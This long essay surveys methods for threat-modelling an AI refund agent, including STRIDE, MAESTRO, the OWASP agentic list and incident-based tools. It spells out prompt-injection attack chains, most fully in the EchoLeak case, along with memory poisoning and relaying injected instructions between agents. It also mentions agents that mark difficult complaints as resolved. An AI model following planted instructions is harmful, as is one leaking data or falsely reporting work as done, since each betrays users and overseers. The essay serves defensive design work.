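Suppose the shop's team uses this card while it is still designing the refund agent. Someone asks who reviews a claim after the agent refuses it, and learns that nobody does. The designer points out that customers who can't explain a problem well in writing would get the same refusal three times. A product manager wonders what will happen after six months, when employees no longer handle ordinary refunds and have become worse at judging unusual ones. A developer adds that if the agent's notes wrongly say a customer has a history of fraud, that customer will never learn why the shop keeps refusing.

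In half an hour, the team has found the customer who cannot reach a person and the false note in memory. Neither the lethal trifecta nor the Rule of Two would have led it to the first. The team might also find the double refund if somebody asks who would notice a wrong payment.

A team looking for harm to people could easily miss an instruction hidden in an email, because people can discuss oversight at length without asking whether an email might contain instructions for the agent. Worse, the team will probably put its oversight where it wouldn't catch an attack. Customers suffer when the agent refuses them a payment, so the team would sensibly have an employee review refusals and let payments go through without review. But an attacker who hides an instruction in an email wants a payment, and no employee would see it.

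A team that looks only for harm can also create a security threat when it tries to remedy the false note. The team might let customers read and correct what the agent has recorded about them. This is fair to the customer whom the agent misjudged, but it also gives an attacker an easy way to write "approved for refunds without proof of purchase" into the agent's memory.

### AI LEGO

Designers can hardly look for harm in a plan that only engineers understand. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who work on AI products and found that technical documents were often too dense or too scattered for product managers and designers, who then depended on developers to interpret them.

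In the web tool AI LEGO, a developer describes the planned system in blocks, one for each stage of development, from formulating the problem through data, model, training and testing to feedback. Each block has a prompt about what to write. A product manager or designer then opens the blocks one at a time and answers a checklist question about each. For example, the question for task definition is about the limits of what the AI should achieve, and the one for testing is whether the performance measures are enough to judge success.

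The tool also has personas of people the product might affect, unlike the persona non grata, who wants to abuse it. The reviewer describes a persona or has a language model (GPT-4 in the study) invent one. The model then writes, as that person, about how the plan might harm them. Earlier software such as AHA! and Farsight also used language models to suggest harms, but with this tool the reviewer still has to work out from the persona's worries what is wrong with the design.

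Wu and colleagues tested the tool with 18 practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. Every developer wrote three plans, and the other two members reviewed them separately, spending about 15 minutes on each. They used a different method each time:

- With a Google Docs document and Harms Modeling, a risk framework from Microsoft, reviewers found 1.9 problems on average.
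- With the blocks and checklist alone, they found 3.7.
- With the blocks, checklist and personas, they found 5.6.

Two of the researchers rated each problem's likelihood and severity on a four-point scale, without knowing which method had produced it. The median likelihood was 2 with Google Docs, 3 with the checklist and 3.25 with the personas added. Severity did not differ significantly, so the tool helped people find more problems and more likely ones, but not more severe ones.

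Unlike most work on these toolkits, the study includes a real comparison. But the first step, from 1.9 to 3.7, is hard to interpret because the developers also wrote the plans with different tools. Reviewers complained about jargon and poor structure in the Google Docs plans, so they may have found more with AI LEGO because its plans were clearer, whether or not the checklist helped. The second step is a better test of the personas because the developers wrote both plans the same way.

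Nobody drew up a full list of valid problems for each plan, so the study doesn't measure what share of them were found. A higher count could still leave out most of them. Some of the problems found were also fairly general, such as the risk that biased data leads to biased decisions on job applicants.

Participants liked the personas best when they were working alone or on an unfamiliar subject. Two designers doubted them, and one said it was impossible to know which of the AI-generated concerns were true or important without separate research. Wu and colleagues agree that the personas are only a starting point. A language model mostly repeats common assumptions about people, so it is unlikely to find a blind spot that only somebody with relevant experience would notice.

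This conflicts with the approach of Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues, who kept AI out of the exercise altogether. The AI LEGO result gives some reason to include AI, since the personas helped uncover about two more problems per review. But the result can't show whether relying on personas makes people worse at imagining harm without them, which is what opponents of using AI fear.

### The Impact Assessment Card

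After a team has found the risks, it has to explain them to whoever approves the product. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) condensed the usual long report into one card. The top of the card gives the system's purpose and its risk level under the EU's AI Act. The card then lists the benefits, each risk and what the company is doing about it, and the data and models the system uses. Check boxes show who faces each risk. The bottom of the card lists ways to report a problem.

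The researchers worked out the card's requirements with 12 people in three focus groups, then tested it online with 235 others. Each participant read about two supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads license plates in the car park. They had a card for one system and a full report for the other, and wrote an email for or against each system. Two researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

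| Group | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers (65) | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts (65) | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public (105) | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

Members of the public wrote better emails with the card than AI developers did with the full report. This suggests that people don't have to be specialists to discuss the risks of a technical system. The report contained much the same information as the card, so the card's format seems to explain the better emails.

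The scoring somewhat favoured the card, because an email got a high mark for giving specific arguments about risks, data, benefits and remedies, which are roughly the card's headings. Some participants also thought the card was too simple for a serious decision, and one developer suspected that something was missing from the big picture. Bogucka and colleagues don't want the card to replace detailed reports.

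The study covers how well people use a list of risks that somebody else has drawn up, but not how well they would find the risks themselves. If the shop's team never thought of hidden instructions, its card would leave them out, however clear it was. But the card could help once the team has a list, because a manager deciding whether the refund agent should pay up to $100 without approval is more likely to read one page than thirty.

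### Two tools from practice

Microsoft's *Think Like an Ethical Design Hacker*, a guide from the company's design staff, brings attackers back into design work. It is for anyone who shapes a product, and describes six "mindsets":

1. Always anticipate misuse.
2. Don't let small details give away a bigger picture.
3. Guard against the abuse of helpful features.
4. Know what is driving the AI's output.
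5. Remove names and other identifiers by default.
6. Build security together with other teams.

Each mindset comes with questions and an example. One question is which invisible automations, such as fetching a file or summarising a message, could create risk if someone manipulated them. A designer could ask this about the refund agent without technical preparation, and the answer would include nearly everything the agent does.

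One example is a support bot that answers a question about a refund. It takes the amount from a live system but makes up how long the payment will take, and the customer can't tell which part is a guess. No attacker is involved, and a security review could easily miss the problem.

The guide also treats EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, as a design failure, because the application fetched an image automatically and gave the user no sign that data was leaving with the request. Microsoft recommends that an assistant read only text the user can see, show when it is processing untrusted content, and ask before it fetches anything from outside. This is good advice for an assistant that a person is actively using. It would help the refund agent less, because no employee is watching the screen and an attacker can write an instruction in the visible text of the email.

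The guide builds on an earlier toolkit that Microsoft gave to more than 22,000 employees. The guide includes no results on whether people who use these materials find more problems.

The second tool looks further ahead. *Foresight Canvas* adapts the futures wheel, a brainstorming method by Jerome Glenn, to AI agents. A team would use it on the refund agent like this:

1. Write the agent's new ability in the middle of a page: "pays refunds under $100 without an employee".
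2. Put the direct effects in a ring around it. Honest customers get their money in minutes. The shop needs fewer support staff.
3. Add a second ring for what follows from those effects. People tell each other which complaints get paid. Nobody is left who can handle a strange case.
4. Keep going outwards. The shop loses money to false claims and tightens its rules, and honest customers start having trouble getting refunds.
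5. Mark each effect as positive, neutral or negative, and note who feels it.
6. Pick out the uncertain or risky effects that need more investigation or a change to the design.

The team then sorts the results into positive, negative, plausible and dystopian futures and decides on safeguards. These categories overlap, since a future can be both negative and plausible. A team may therefore prefer to rank effects by likelihood and severity, which the canvas also recommends.

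The wheel is good at finding harms that build up slowly, and it sometimes leads indirectly to an attacker, as with the customers who share successful complaints. *Foresight Canvas* lists misuse among the things it should reveal, but none of the steps includes looking for it. A team that didn't already know about injection would find it only by luck.

### Tools made for models that predict or generate

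The main objection to this approach is that its best-tested tools were developed for models that produce a score, a ranking or an image for a person to use. But an agent reads what strangers write and acts on it.

None of the test cases involved an agent that calls tools while an attacker tries to steer it. AI LEGO's participants reviewed plans for image generation, gunshot detection, résumé screening, vaccine allocation and credit assessment. The Impact Assessment Card covered a checkout and a license plate reader. The designers in the toolkit study invented products for students and neighbours.

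The wording of AI LEGO's checklist has the same gap, since none of its questions mentions tools, permissions or untrusted content. One question is about how training might go wrong, which is of little use to a shop that pays to use another company's finished model. The developer's prompts for generative AI cover the base model, the fine-tuning and the prompting techniques, but not which systems the model can reach. A careful reviewer could raise the refund tool under task definition, where the question is about limits, but would have to think of it unaided.

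The Envisioning Toolkit comes a little closer, because "act" is one of its eight capabilities. But Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues don't discuss attackers, permissions or untrusted content when they present it. The card topics that came up in their interviews, such as autonomy, trustworthiness, cultural sensitivity and human oversight, are about a product's relationship with the people it serves. The Impact Assessment Card has sections for data and models but none for what the system can do with other software.

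People looking for harm do notice some security problems. Some of AI LEGO's participants, for example, raised data leaks, including leaks from the cloud service a system would run on. But such people tend to think of security as protecting stored data, and an agent can give data away or spend money even when its storage is secure.

### Adding the missing questions

Defenders of harm-centred methods can reply that missing questions are easy to add. A team could add a block to AI LEGO for tools and permissions, with a question such as "What is the worst thing a stranger could get the agent to do by writing to it?" One developer in the study had already suggested prompts for particular kinds of product. Microsoft's guide discusses prompt injection and hidden automation in ordinary language, which shows that designers can work with this kind of question.

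The personas would need a slightly different change. AI LEGO instructs the language model to voice a person's concerns about the plan's negative impact on them, which assumes that everyone is a potential victim. Rita, who resells household goods and wants free kettles, has no concerns about the refund agent because she would benefit from it. For her, the model should be told to describe what she would try. A team could run both versions, using the original instruction for a customer who can't get a refund and the new one for a customer who gets twelve.

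This reply is convincing about the wording, and a combined list would probably serve most product teams better than either half alone. But someone has to know enough about attacks to write the new questions. None of the evaluations tested such a list, so the gains Wu and colleagues measured may not carry over to it. The team also needs to know its own system. To say what a stranger could make the refund agent do, it has to know everywhere outside text gets in and everything the agent can reach from there, which a card about human values won't cover.

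## The view that agents need a system diagram and security knowledge

Security specialists usually begin by drawing a diagram of the system. They think that what an attacker can do depends on how data and authority move through the product, which a product description doesn't show. Two shops might both say their agent "answers complaints and handles refunds", although one agent drafts refunds for an employee to send and the other pays them itself. A hidden instruction in an email would waste a few minutes at the first shop but cost the second one money. Somebody has to trace the route from the inbox to the payment service to see this difference.

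The team needs a diagram of the system, though a rough sketch is enough. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen point out that a system that keeps all its data in one place has different weaknesses from one that spreads the data around. Until a team has made a few design decisions like this, it can only guess which threats are realistic.

The specialists also think reading the diagram takes security knowledge. Keren Katz, who co-led OWASP's work on a list of risks for agents, said in the announcement (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025) that protecting a company takes both strong security intuition and a deep understanding of how agents work. A product team can learn how agents work while building one, but it may have nobody with strong security intuition.

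### How STRIDE works

Scandariato and colleagues divide a STRIDE analysis into four steps.

The team first draws a data flow diagram, which shows how data moves through a system. People and outside systems are "external entities", software that acts on data is a "process", a database or file is a "data store", and each arrow between them is a "data flow". The team starts by drawing the whole system as one shape surrounded by the external entities, then adds the parts inside it, and one extra level of detail is often enough.

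On the same drawing, the team marks trust boundaries, which are lines where data passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. These boundaries are fixed in conventional software. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a web server that trusts its database, behind a gateway that checks credentials. The team also writes down its assumptions, such as whether anyone could listen in on a connection.

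In the second step, the team looks up which threats apply to each element:

| Threat | What it means | External entities | Processes | Data stores | Data flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or program | Yes | Yes | | |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny having done something | Yes | Yes | | |
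| Information disclosure | Getting private information | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable to its users | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Getting access that the system normally protects | | Yes | | |

A word like "tampering" is too general to act on, so the third step uses threat trees. A threat tree starts with a general threat at the top and branches into more specific ways of carrying it out. The standard book on STRIDE has 12 of them. The team works down each tree and keeps the branches that fit its system. If the team has assumed that a connection has no encryption, for example, it can skip every branch about breaking the encryption, because an attacker could read the traffic without doing so.

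The last step is to document the threats. STRIDE has no fixed format for this. Scandariato and colleagues used "misuse cases", which describe an attack step by step, much as a product team describes normal use. Each misuse case also lists points where the system could prevent or detect the attack, and these points later become security requirements.

In one study, diagrams with an average of 14 elements yielded an average of 214 possible threats. Teams therefore group similar elements and analyse each group once, which saves a lot of work as long as the elements are in fact similar.

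### The refund agent as a diagram

A simple diagram of the refund agent has six parts. The customer and the payment company are external entities. The order database and the notes on customers are data stores. The language model is a process, and so is the agent software, which assembles the text and runs the tools. One arrow runs in each direction between the agent software and each of the other five parts, which makes ten data flows.

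One trust boundary separates the customer from the agent software, and another separates the agent software from the payment company. If the shop rents its model from a supplier, a third separates the agent software from the model. A beginner could easily miss the boundary around the notes, which look like the shop's own data but include text that customers wrote.

The two external entities have 2 threat types each, the two processes have 6 each, and the two stores and ten flows have 3 each. That adds up to 52 combinations to consider before anyone opens a threat tree. Three of them might lead to these threats:

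1. **Repudiation, customer.** A customer denies having sent the email that led to a refund. If the shop kept only a record of the payment, it can't tell whether the customer is lying or somebody forged the email. The team decides to keep the email and the text that the software assembled from it.
2. **Denial of service, agent software.** Somebody sends 50,000 long emails overnight. Honest customers wait for days, and a shop that pays its model supplier by the amount of text gets a large bill as well. The team limits how many emails the agent will process from one sender, and how much it may spend in a day.
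3. **Information disclosure, flow to the payment company.** The agent software sends a secret key with every refund request. A thief who copies the key can ask the payment company for refunds directly. The $100 limit doesn't help if only the shop's own software enforces it, so the team asks the payment company to enforce it too.

The third threat is a good reason to draw a system diagram. Everyone on the team knew about the $100 limit, but it looks weak only when someone asks which part of the diagram enforces it.

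The table is less helpful when an attacker hides an instruction in an email. If the attacker writes from their own address, the sender isn't spoofed, and the attack isn't obviously tampering either, because nobody changed the email in transit. An experienced analyst might call it elevation of privilege, since a stranger can now use the refund tool. A beginner who reads that term will more likely think of a stolen administrator password.

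### EchoLeak

The best-known attack of this kind is EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching that person's email, files and chats and giving the relevant passages to a language model. Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, showed that an outsider could steal internal data by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the group's own account. In outline, the attack worked like this:

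1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. They read as if they were meant for the employee, and the email never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let it through.
2. Some time later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot's search turned up the email and put it into the same text as internal documents.
3. The model followed the instructions. It picked out sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image in its reply.
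4. The employee's browser tried to load the image. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from elsewhere, and it passed the request on to the attacker.

The employee never had to click on anything or even open the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. There is no evidence that anyone used it against a real customer.

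Ravia calls the central weakness an "LLM scope violation," in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. An outside email should have no more access to internal files than its sender has, but in Copilot it effectively had the employee's access because the model read it on the employee's behalf. Ravia's company sells protection against such attacks, so its broader warnings call for some caution, but Microsoft accepted the report and issued a fix.

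### Why a component review can miss it

In *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), Christian Schneider, a security architect who reviews agents for companies, uses EchoLeak to explain what goes wrong when a team applies STRIDE one element at a time. The example is a review of an office assistant much like Copilot. The mailbox requires a login, and the search filters the documents it retrieves. Only authorised people can reach the model and its standing instructions. The tools are on an approved list and check permissions. Each part passes the review, but the assistant as a whole can still leak data.

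The refund agent could pass in the same way. When a hidden instruction makes it pay $90 for a lamp nobody returned, it takes only permitted steps, in a normal order. The payment is wrong because of who caused it, and no single part of the system holds that information.

Schneider gives three reasons why STRIDE has trouble with AI agents. An attacker's text can stay in the agent's context or memory and influence later decisions, and none of the six STRIDE categories covers that. The harm comes from a chain of events, but the reviewer assesses each event separately. The harm can also occur without any part of the system malfunctioning.

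The element table also fits agents poorly, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security consultancy Bishop Fox. STRIDE assigns threats by element type, but an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. To the payment company, the shop's refund agent looks like an external customer making requests, so a reviewer who treats it only as a process may never ask who else could give it instructions. Leath and Huang add that the model chooses its tools while the agent is running, so a diagram drawn beforehand shows where data could go but not the route it will take.

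These criticisms are fair, but Schneider's review is an illustration, not a record of how Microsoft examined Copilot. A careful analyst could also have found the leak with the ordinary table, which applies information disclosure to every data flow. Copilot's replies caused the employee's browser to send a request to an outside server, and the analyst would have needed to draw that request as an arrow in the diagram.

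### Following the whole path

To address this, Schneider applies the same questions to the whole route of an attack. The method still uses STRIDE for individual components, and adds five "zones" that an attack can pass through: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents. The team picks an entry point, imagines a realistic attack and follows it from zone to zone, asking at each handover what could go wrong and what would stop it.

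At the shop, the team might start by tracing the text of an email. The text enters the agent's context, where the model may take it for an instruction. The model can then request a refund, and that request goes directly to the payment company. The model can also write a note about the customer. That note returns to the context the next time the customer writes, perhaps two months later, so the team has found a second route from the email to the payment.

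The team then turns the most dangerous routes into an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it underneath. For the goal "the shop pays for an order nobody returned", three things must all happen:

- The attacker's text reaches the model, through an email, an attachment **or** a stored note.
- The model follows it.
- The payment goes through without an independent check.

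Because the attacker needs all three conditions, the team can stop the attack by reliably blocking any one of them. Blocking the first is difficult because the attacker's text can reach the agent in three ways. A filter could make the second less likely. *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider's slides for a conference talk, uses the example of a filter that catches about 85% of injections. If each email independently has a 15% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 has a 96% chance of getting at least one through. Waiting for the warehouse scan before paying would block the third condition, even when the attacker's text comes from a stored note.

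Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion about EchoLeak. They recommend several layers of protection, including separating outside emails from internal documents and strictly limiting where a reply can load images from. They worked from public information and ran no experiments. They write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, but their table of defences shows a similar control failing to stop the final theft.

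Following the path matters even more when there are several agents, because an outsider can use the agent that is easiest to reach to direct the one with the most power. Schneider's slides include a customer service system in which one agent talks to customers, a second looks up information, a third moves money and a fourth supervises. A hidden instruction enters through the first agent, which passes it along as part of an ordinary request. The third agent carries it out because it treats requests from the other agents as trusted, and the supervisor records a normal transaction.

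People without security training can do some of this work. Microsoft advises teams to map where untrusted data enters and to decide what the system must never do. A product manager at the shop could write "the agent never sends money anywhere except to the card that paid for the order" and ask a developer which part of the system enforces it. Schneider suggests writing "evil user stories" in the format that product teams already use, such as "As a reseller, I want the agent to treat my email as an instruction from the shop, so that I get refunds for things I keep." Willison classes EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta, which means the three-part check would have caught it too.

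Teams without security training find it harder to judge the answers. Schneider's slides end with a checklist for the handovers between zones, and according to the slides, a team that can't answer "yes" has a gap. But for the question of whether unchecked tool output can enter permanent memory, "yes" is the dangerous answer. A specialist would notice this immediately, but a product manager working alone might tick the box without seeing the problem.

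### MAESTRO

Specialists have also written frameworks for agents, so that each team doesn't have to work out the threats from scratch. MAESTRO comes from Ken Huang and the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE is a good start but doesn't cover attacks on machine learning, unpredictable decisions or interactions between agents. The original version divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers. At the shop they might look like this:

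1. **Foundation models:** the language model. Somebody may have built in a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.
2. **Data operations:** the order database, the notes and the software that retrieves them. An attacker could alter a record.
3. **Agent frameworks:** the ready-made code on which the developers built the agent. A library might contain malicious code.
4. **Deployment and infrastructure:** the servers. An intruder on one server could move on to the others.
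5. **Evaluation and observability:** tests, logs and monitoring. Customers' addresses could leak through a log.
6. **Security and compliance:** protection across all the other layers, including AI that the shop uses for security. An attacker could learn to get past an AI filter.
7. **Agent ecosystem:** the place where agents meet users, business software and other agents. Huang puts tool misuse and manipulated goals here.

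The team sorts its system into the layers and looks for threats within each layer, then for attacks that cross layers. In one of Huang's examples, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next model update. The team then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans countermeasures, and keeps monitoring as the system changes.

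The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* for open peer review in June 2026. It has ten layers instead of seven, arranged in three groups, and puts more emphasis on governance, identity and monitoring.

Huang wrote MAESTRO for security engineers, AI researchers and developers, but a product manager could still use its layers as an agenda and ask who is responsible for each one. At a small company, suppliers would maintain the model and most of the servers, so the team could send them questions about those and spend its own time on the data, the tools and the customers.

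Sorting the parts into layers is harder than it looks. Huang lists tool misuse in layer 7. A year later, Leath and Huang put the ability to carry out actions in layer 3 and describe layer 4, originally the infrastructure layer, as the one where tools act on the outside world. Since the framework's own author has placed tools in three different layers, a designer can hardly be sure where the refund tool goes. The choice of layer may not matter much, as long as the team discusses the refund tool somewhere.

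Leath and Huang also report that most teams they worked with had read about MAESTRO and agreed with it, but had then gone back to their old code scanners.

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

The OWASP list is shorter and easier to read. More than 100 people contributed to it, and its review board included members from the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate most of the ten entries with real incidents, such as EchoLeak for the first. The last column below gives examples for the refund agent.

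| Entry | In plain words | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text gives the agent a different goal | An email turns "assess this complaint" into "pay this customer" |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent does harm with a tool it may use | It pays for an order nobody returned |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses more authority than the person or task should have | A customer gets it to open a stranger's order |
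| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component is malicious or compromised | A parcel-tracking tool starts returning hidden instructions |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent ends up running harmful code | Probably nothing, unless somebody lets it run scripts |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False or malicious content affects later work | A planted note excuses a customer from providing proof |
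| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from each other | Nothing until the shop adds a second agent |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected systems | A false return makes the shop sell a kettle it doesn't have |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation gets a person to approve something harmful | An employee approves a refund after reading only the agent's summary |
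| 10. Rogue agents | The agent pursues its own course and may hide it | It marks difficult complaints as resolved |

A team without security training could fill in the last column itself, which is probably the most useful thing it could do with the list. It can also set entries aside, as the shop might with 5 and 7, provided it looks at them again when the agent gets new abilities. The entries are less precise than the table suggests. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe rogue agents as showing misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, while Schneider's slides describe them as agents that nobody approved but everyone relies on, which is a different problem with different solutions.

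The list also doesn't show a team where to look in its own system. Schneider uses it after tracing an attack, mainly to name each step and look up countermeasures. In May 2026, OWASP connected the ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a standard under which outside auditors certify AI agents. According to Schneider, OWASP warns that a link between a risk and a requirement means only that the requirement is relevant. A company can therefore meet every requirement listed for a risk and still be exposed to it, and noticing this takes some security knowledge.

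### The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

The third framework requires less from the people who fill it in. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) wrote it, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, for organisations that have many agents to check. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. All three consider threat modelling highly complex, especially for developers without security training, so their framework starts with the question of what an agent can do, which most people can answer.

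For the refund agent, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. **List the capabilities.** The framework has a menu of them, such as running code, searching the internet and managing files. The refund agent carries out "business transactions", sends "official communication" on the shop's behalf and manages data. It also talks to customers in ordinary language.
2. **Look up the risks.** Each capability has entries in a risk register. Business transactions come with two: payments outside the approved limits, and leaks of the credentials used to make them. Official communication includes the risk that the agent promises something the shop can't deliver. Other risks come from parts that every agent has, such as its model and instructions, and from the design of the system, including permissions and monitoring.
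3. **Score them.** The team rates the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5 and drops those below a threshold that the organisation has set.
4. **Apply the controls.** Each remaining risk has a list of countermeasures in three levels, from essential to recommended for high-risk systems.

One worked example lists 38 risks for an invented research assistant that searches the web. After scoring, 10 remain, with 17 controls. For an invented coding agent, 25 of 48 risks remain, partly because its company has set a lower threshold.

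The register covers accidents as well as attacks. Each risk in it comes from a failure of the agent, outside manipulation, or a tool or resource that doesn't work properly. The double refund after a timeout would fit the last category, but STRIDE has no obvious place for it.

A product manager and a developer could do the first two steps without help, but the register can mislead them. It names prompt injection under internet access and computer use (control of a screen and mouse), and the refund agent has neither capability. A team that looks up only its own agent's capabilities would have to recognise the same danger under another heading, such as the entry on untrusted input in the agent's instructions. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection may not make that connection.

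Scoring can also leave out serious risks. In the research assistant's case, a risk must score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so a catastrophic but fairly unlikely event would drop off the list. Microsoft argues instead that impact should decide what gets attention, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a very large system. The shop is much smaller, but its team would also have to guess how likely an attack is, with no experience to go on.

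Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically. The examples show that people can follow the procedure, but not that a team using it finds more of the real risks than it would have otherwise.

### The cost, and the case for a short review

One objection is that most companies don't have the time or expertise for this. Scandariato and colleagues' student teams spent an average of 25 person-hours on a STRIDE analysis, even after attending lectures on it. A threat model also goes out of date, Leath and Huang warn, when a developer adds a tool, edits the instructions or connects a new memory, and a small product team may do all three in a month. If every change has to wait for a security specialist, teams will probably stop asking for reviews.

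Defenders reply that the specialist only needs to review the work. The product team, which knows the system best, draws the diagram and lists the agent's capabilities and the obvious risks. Khoo and colleagues propose this kind of division, with developers filling in simple forms and a central team validating them. If a company has 40 agents and each review takes two hours, the specialist needs 80 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for 40 analyses the size of the students'. The product teams still have to put in time, but they are less scarce than specialists.

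Leath and Huang propose automating part of the review with TITO, a program that scans an agent's code whenever a developer proposes a change and reports any new threats. It can keep a threat model current without a meeting. But TITO can't run until there is code to scan, and by then the team has usually decided what the agent may read and do. It also produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, and someone has to sort through them.

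The division of labour is sensible and probably the only version of this view that a small company could adopt. Its weakness is that the reviewer sees only what the team chose to draw. If the diagram of Copilot had omitted the arrow for images, a specialist who checked only the existing arrows would have approved it. A good reviewer would therefore spend much of the two hours asking about things that aren't in the diagram: what else the agent reads, what happens automatically when somebody opens its reply, and who can write to its memory. Product teams can answer those questions quickly, but they may not know to ask them.

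## The view that teams should start from past incidents and software assistants

Cards, system diagrams and questions about values all rely on the team to imagine what could go wrong. Some researchers consider that the hardest part, because people are bad at imagining failures they have never seen. They propose showing the team real failures of similar products, or having software draft a list of threats, and asking the team to judge which apply. A product manager who would never have thought of an instruction hidden in an email can read about EchoLeak and ask whether the same thing could happen at the shop.

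### What people think of without help

For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked ten Google employees how they write instructions for AI prototypes. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about possible harms while writing, but none of the six without that expertise did. Participants in a larger, later study said the hardest part of foreseeing harm was imagining how different people would use a product.

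*RiskRAG* (2025) found that only 14% of model cards, the short documents that describe an AI model to its users, mention any risks, and that 96% of those copy from a small set of other cards. The paper's software, also called RiskRAG, instead drafts a report from 600 real incidents. The paper found that using it encouraged developers, designers and media professionals to choose models more carefully.

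Even specialists overlook harms. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, asked nine responsible-AI professionals to brainstorm harms from a hypothetical system, then showed them a generated list. All nine found plausible harms on it that they believed they would have missed. One had forgotten about the stress on content moderators. The professionals may have misjudged what they would have thought of with another half hour, but they clearly learned something from the list.

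### How RiskLens chooses incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that searches 2,034 recorded AI incidents for the ones most relevant to a new product. The incidents come from AIAAIC, a public record of failures and controversies involving AI.

The difficulty is deciding which incidents are relevant. For Selzy, an email marketing tool, a search that compared only the wording of descriptions suggested a case in which Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous physical challenge. RiskLens suggested one in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, which somebody could plausibly do with Selzy too. It works in three steps:

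1. **Describe the product.** A language model, GPT-4o, reads a short description and picks one value from a fixed list for each of eight attributes. These are the type of technology, the kind of model, the field of use, where the product runs, its scale, its users, how they interact with it and what it produces.
2. **Score the incidents.** RiskLens has described every incident in the same way. Each attribute on which the product and an incident match adds points, from 1.18 for the type of technology down to 0.49 for the way people interact with it. Similar wording adds up to about 0.50. A formula turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.
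3. **Explain the results.** The user sees the five incidents with the highest scores. For each one, a language model explains why it might apply, describes how a similar failure could happen in this product and suggests remedies. The user can correct the system's ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency.

Suppose one incident matches the refund agent on technology, field of use and where it runs, which adds 3.10 points. Another matches on users, interaction and output, which adds 1.90 points. The first ranks higher no matter how closely the second's wording resembles the shop's description.

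An incident from another industry can still be useful. For a digital wallet, RiskLens suggested a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account details. If the shop's team saw this incident, it could ask the questions that Tang and colleagues recommend: what made the failure possible, whether the same conditions exist in its own product, and what would prevent it. The refund agent can open every order in the shop, so the team would probably soon realize that the agent might confuse two customers with the same surname and show one the other's order.

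### How well RiskLens works

To test the rankings, Tang and colleagues took 50 products that RiskLens had not trained on and compared the five incidents it suggested for each with the five from a search by wording alone. GPT-4o chose the more relevant incident in each pair, without being told which method had produced it, and picked RiskLens's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). The result was similar for 150 newer products, where GPT-4o picked RiskLens's first suggestion for 128 (85%).

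GPT-4o had also rated the 50,000 examples from which RiskLens learned how many points to give each attribute, so the test partly measures how well RiskLens learned to match GPT-4o's ratings. As a check, one researcher judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the judgments, which matched GPT-4o's on 43 pairs. This makes the result more credible, though a judge from outside the research team would have been better. A suggestion can also be rated above a poor alternative and still be of little use to a product team.

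The researchers then watched 21 people use the system, all of them graduate students or researchers who had recently worked with AI. Each participant chose or invented a product, drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks, explored the incidents and revised the diagram. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, clarity and confidence. One said that a first judgment had been "just like a gut feeling" and that the incident reports made it easier to defend.

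These ratings are weak evidence that the plans improved. Nobody else rated the plans, and the study had no comparison group, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Most people who spend an hour revising a plan will think the second version is better.

Based on the participants' comments, the researchers added 13 attributes, such as existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and how a failure happened. GPT-4o then picked RiskLens in 91% of comparisons, up from 86%. But the researchers had also given GPT-4o new judging criteria based on the same comments, so the rise doesn't show that the suggestions got better.

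### The earlier tools: AHA! and Farsight

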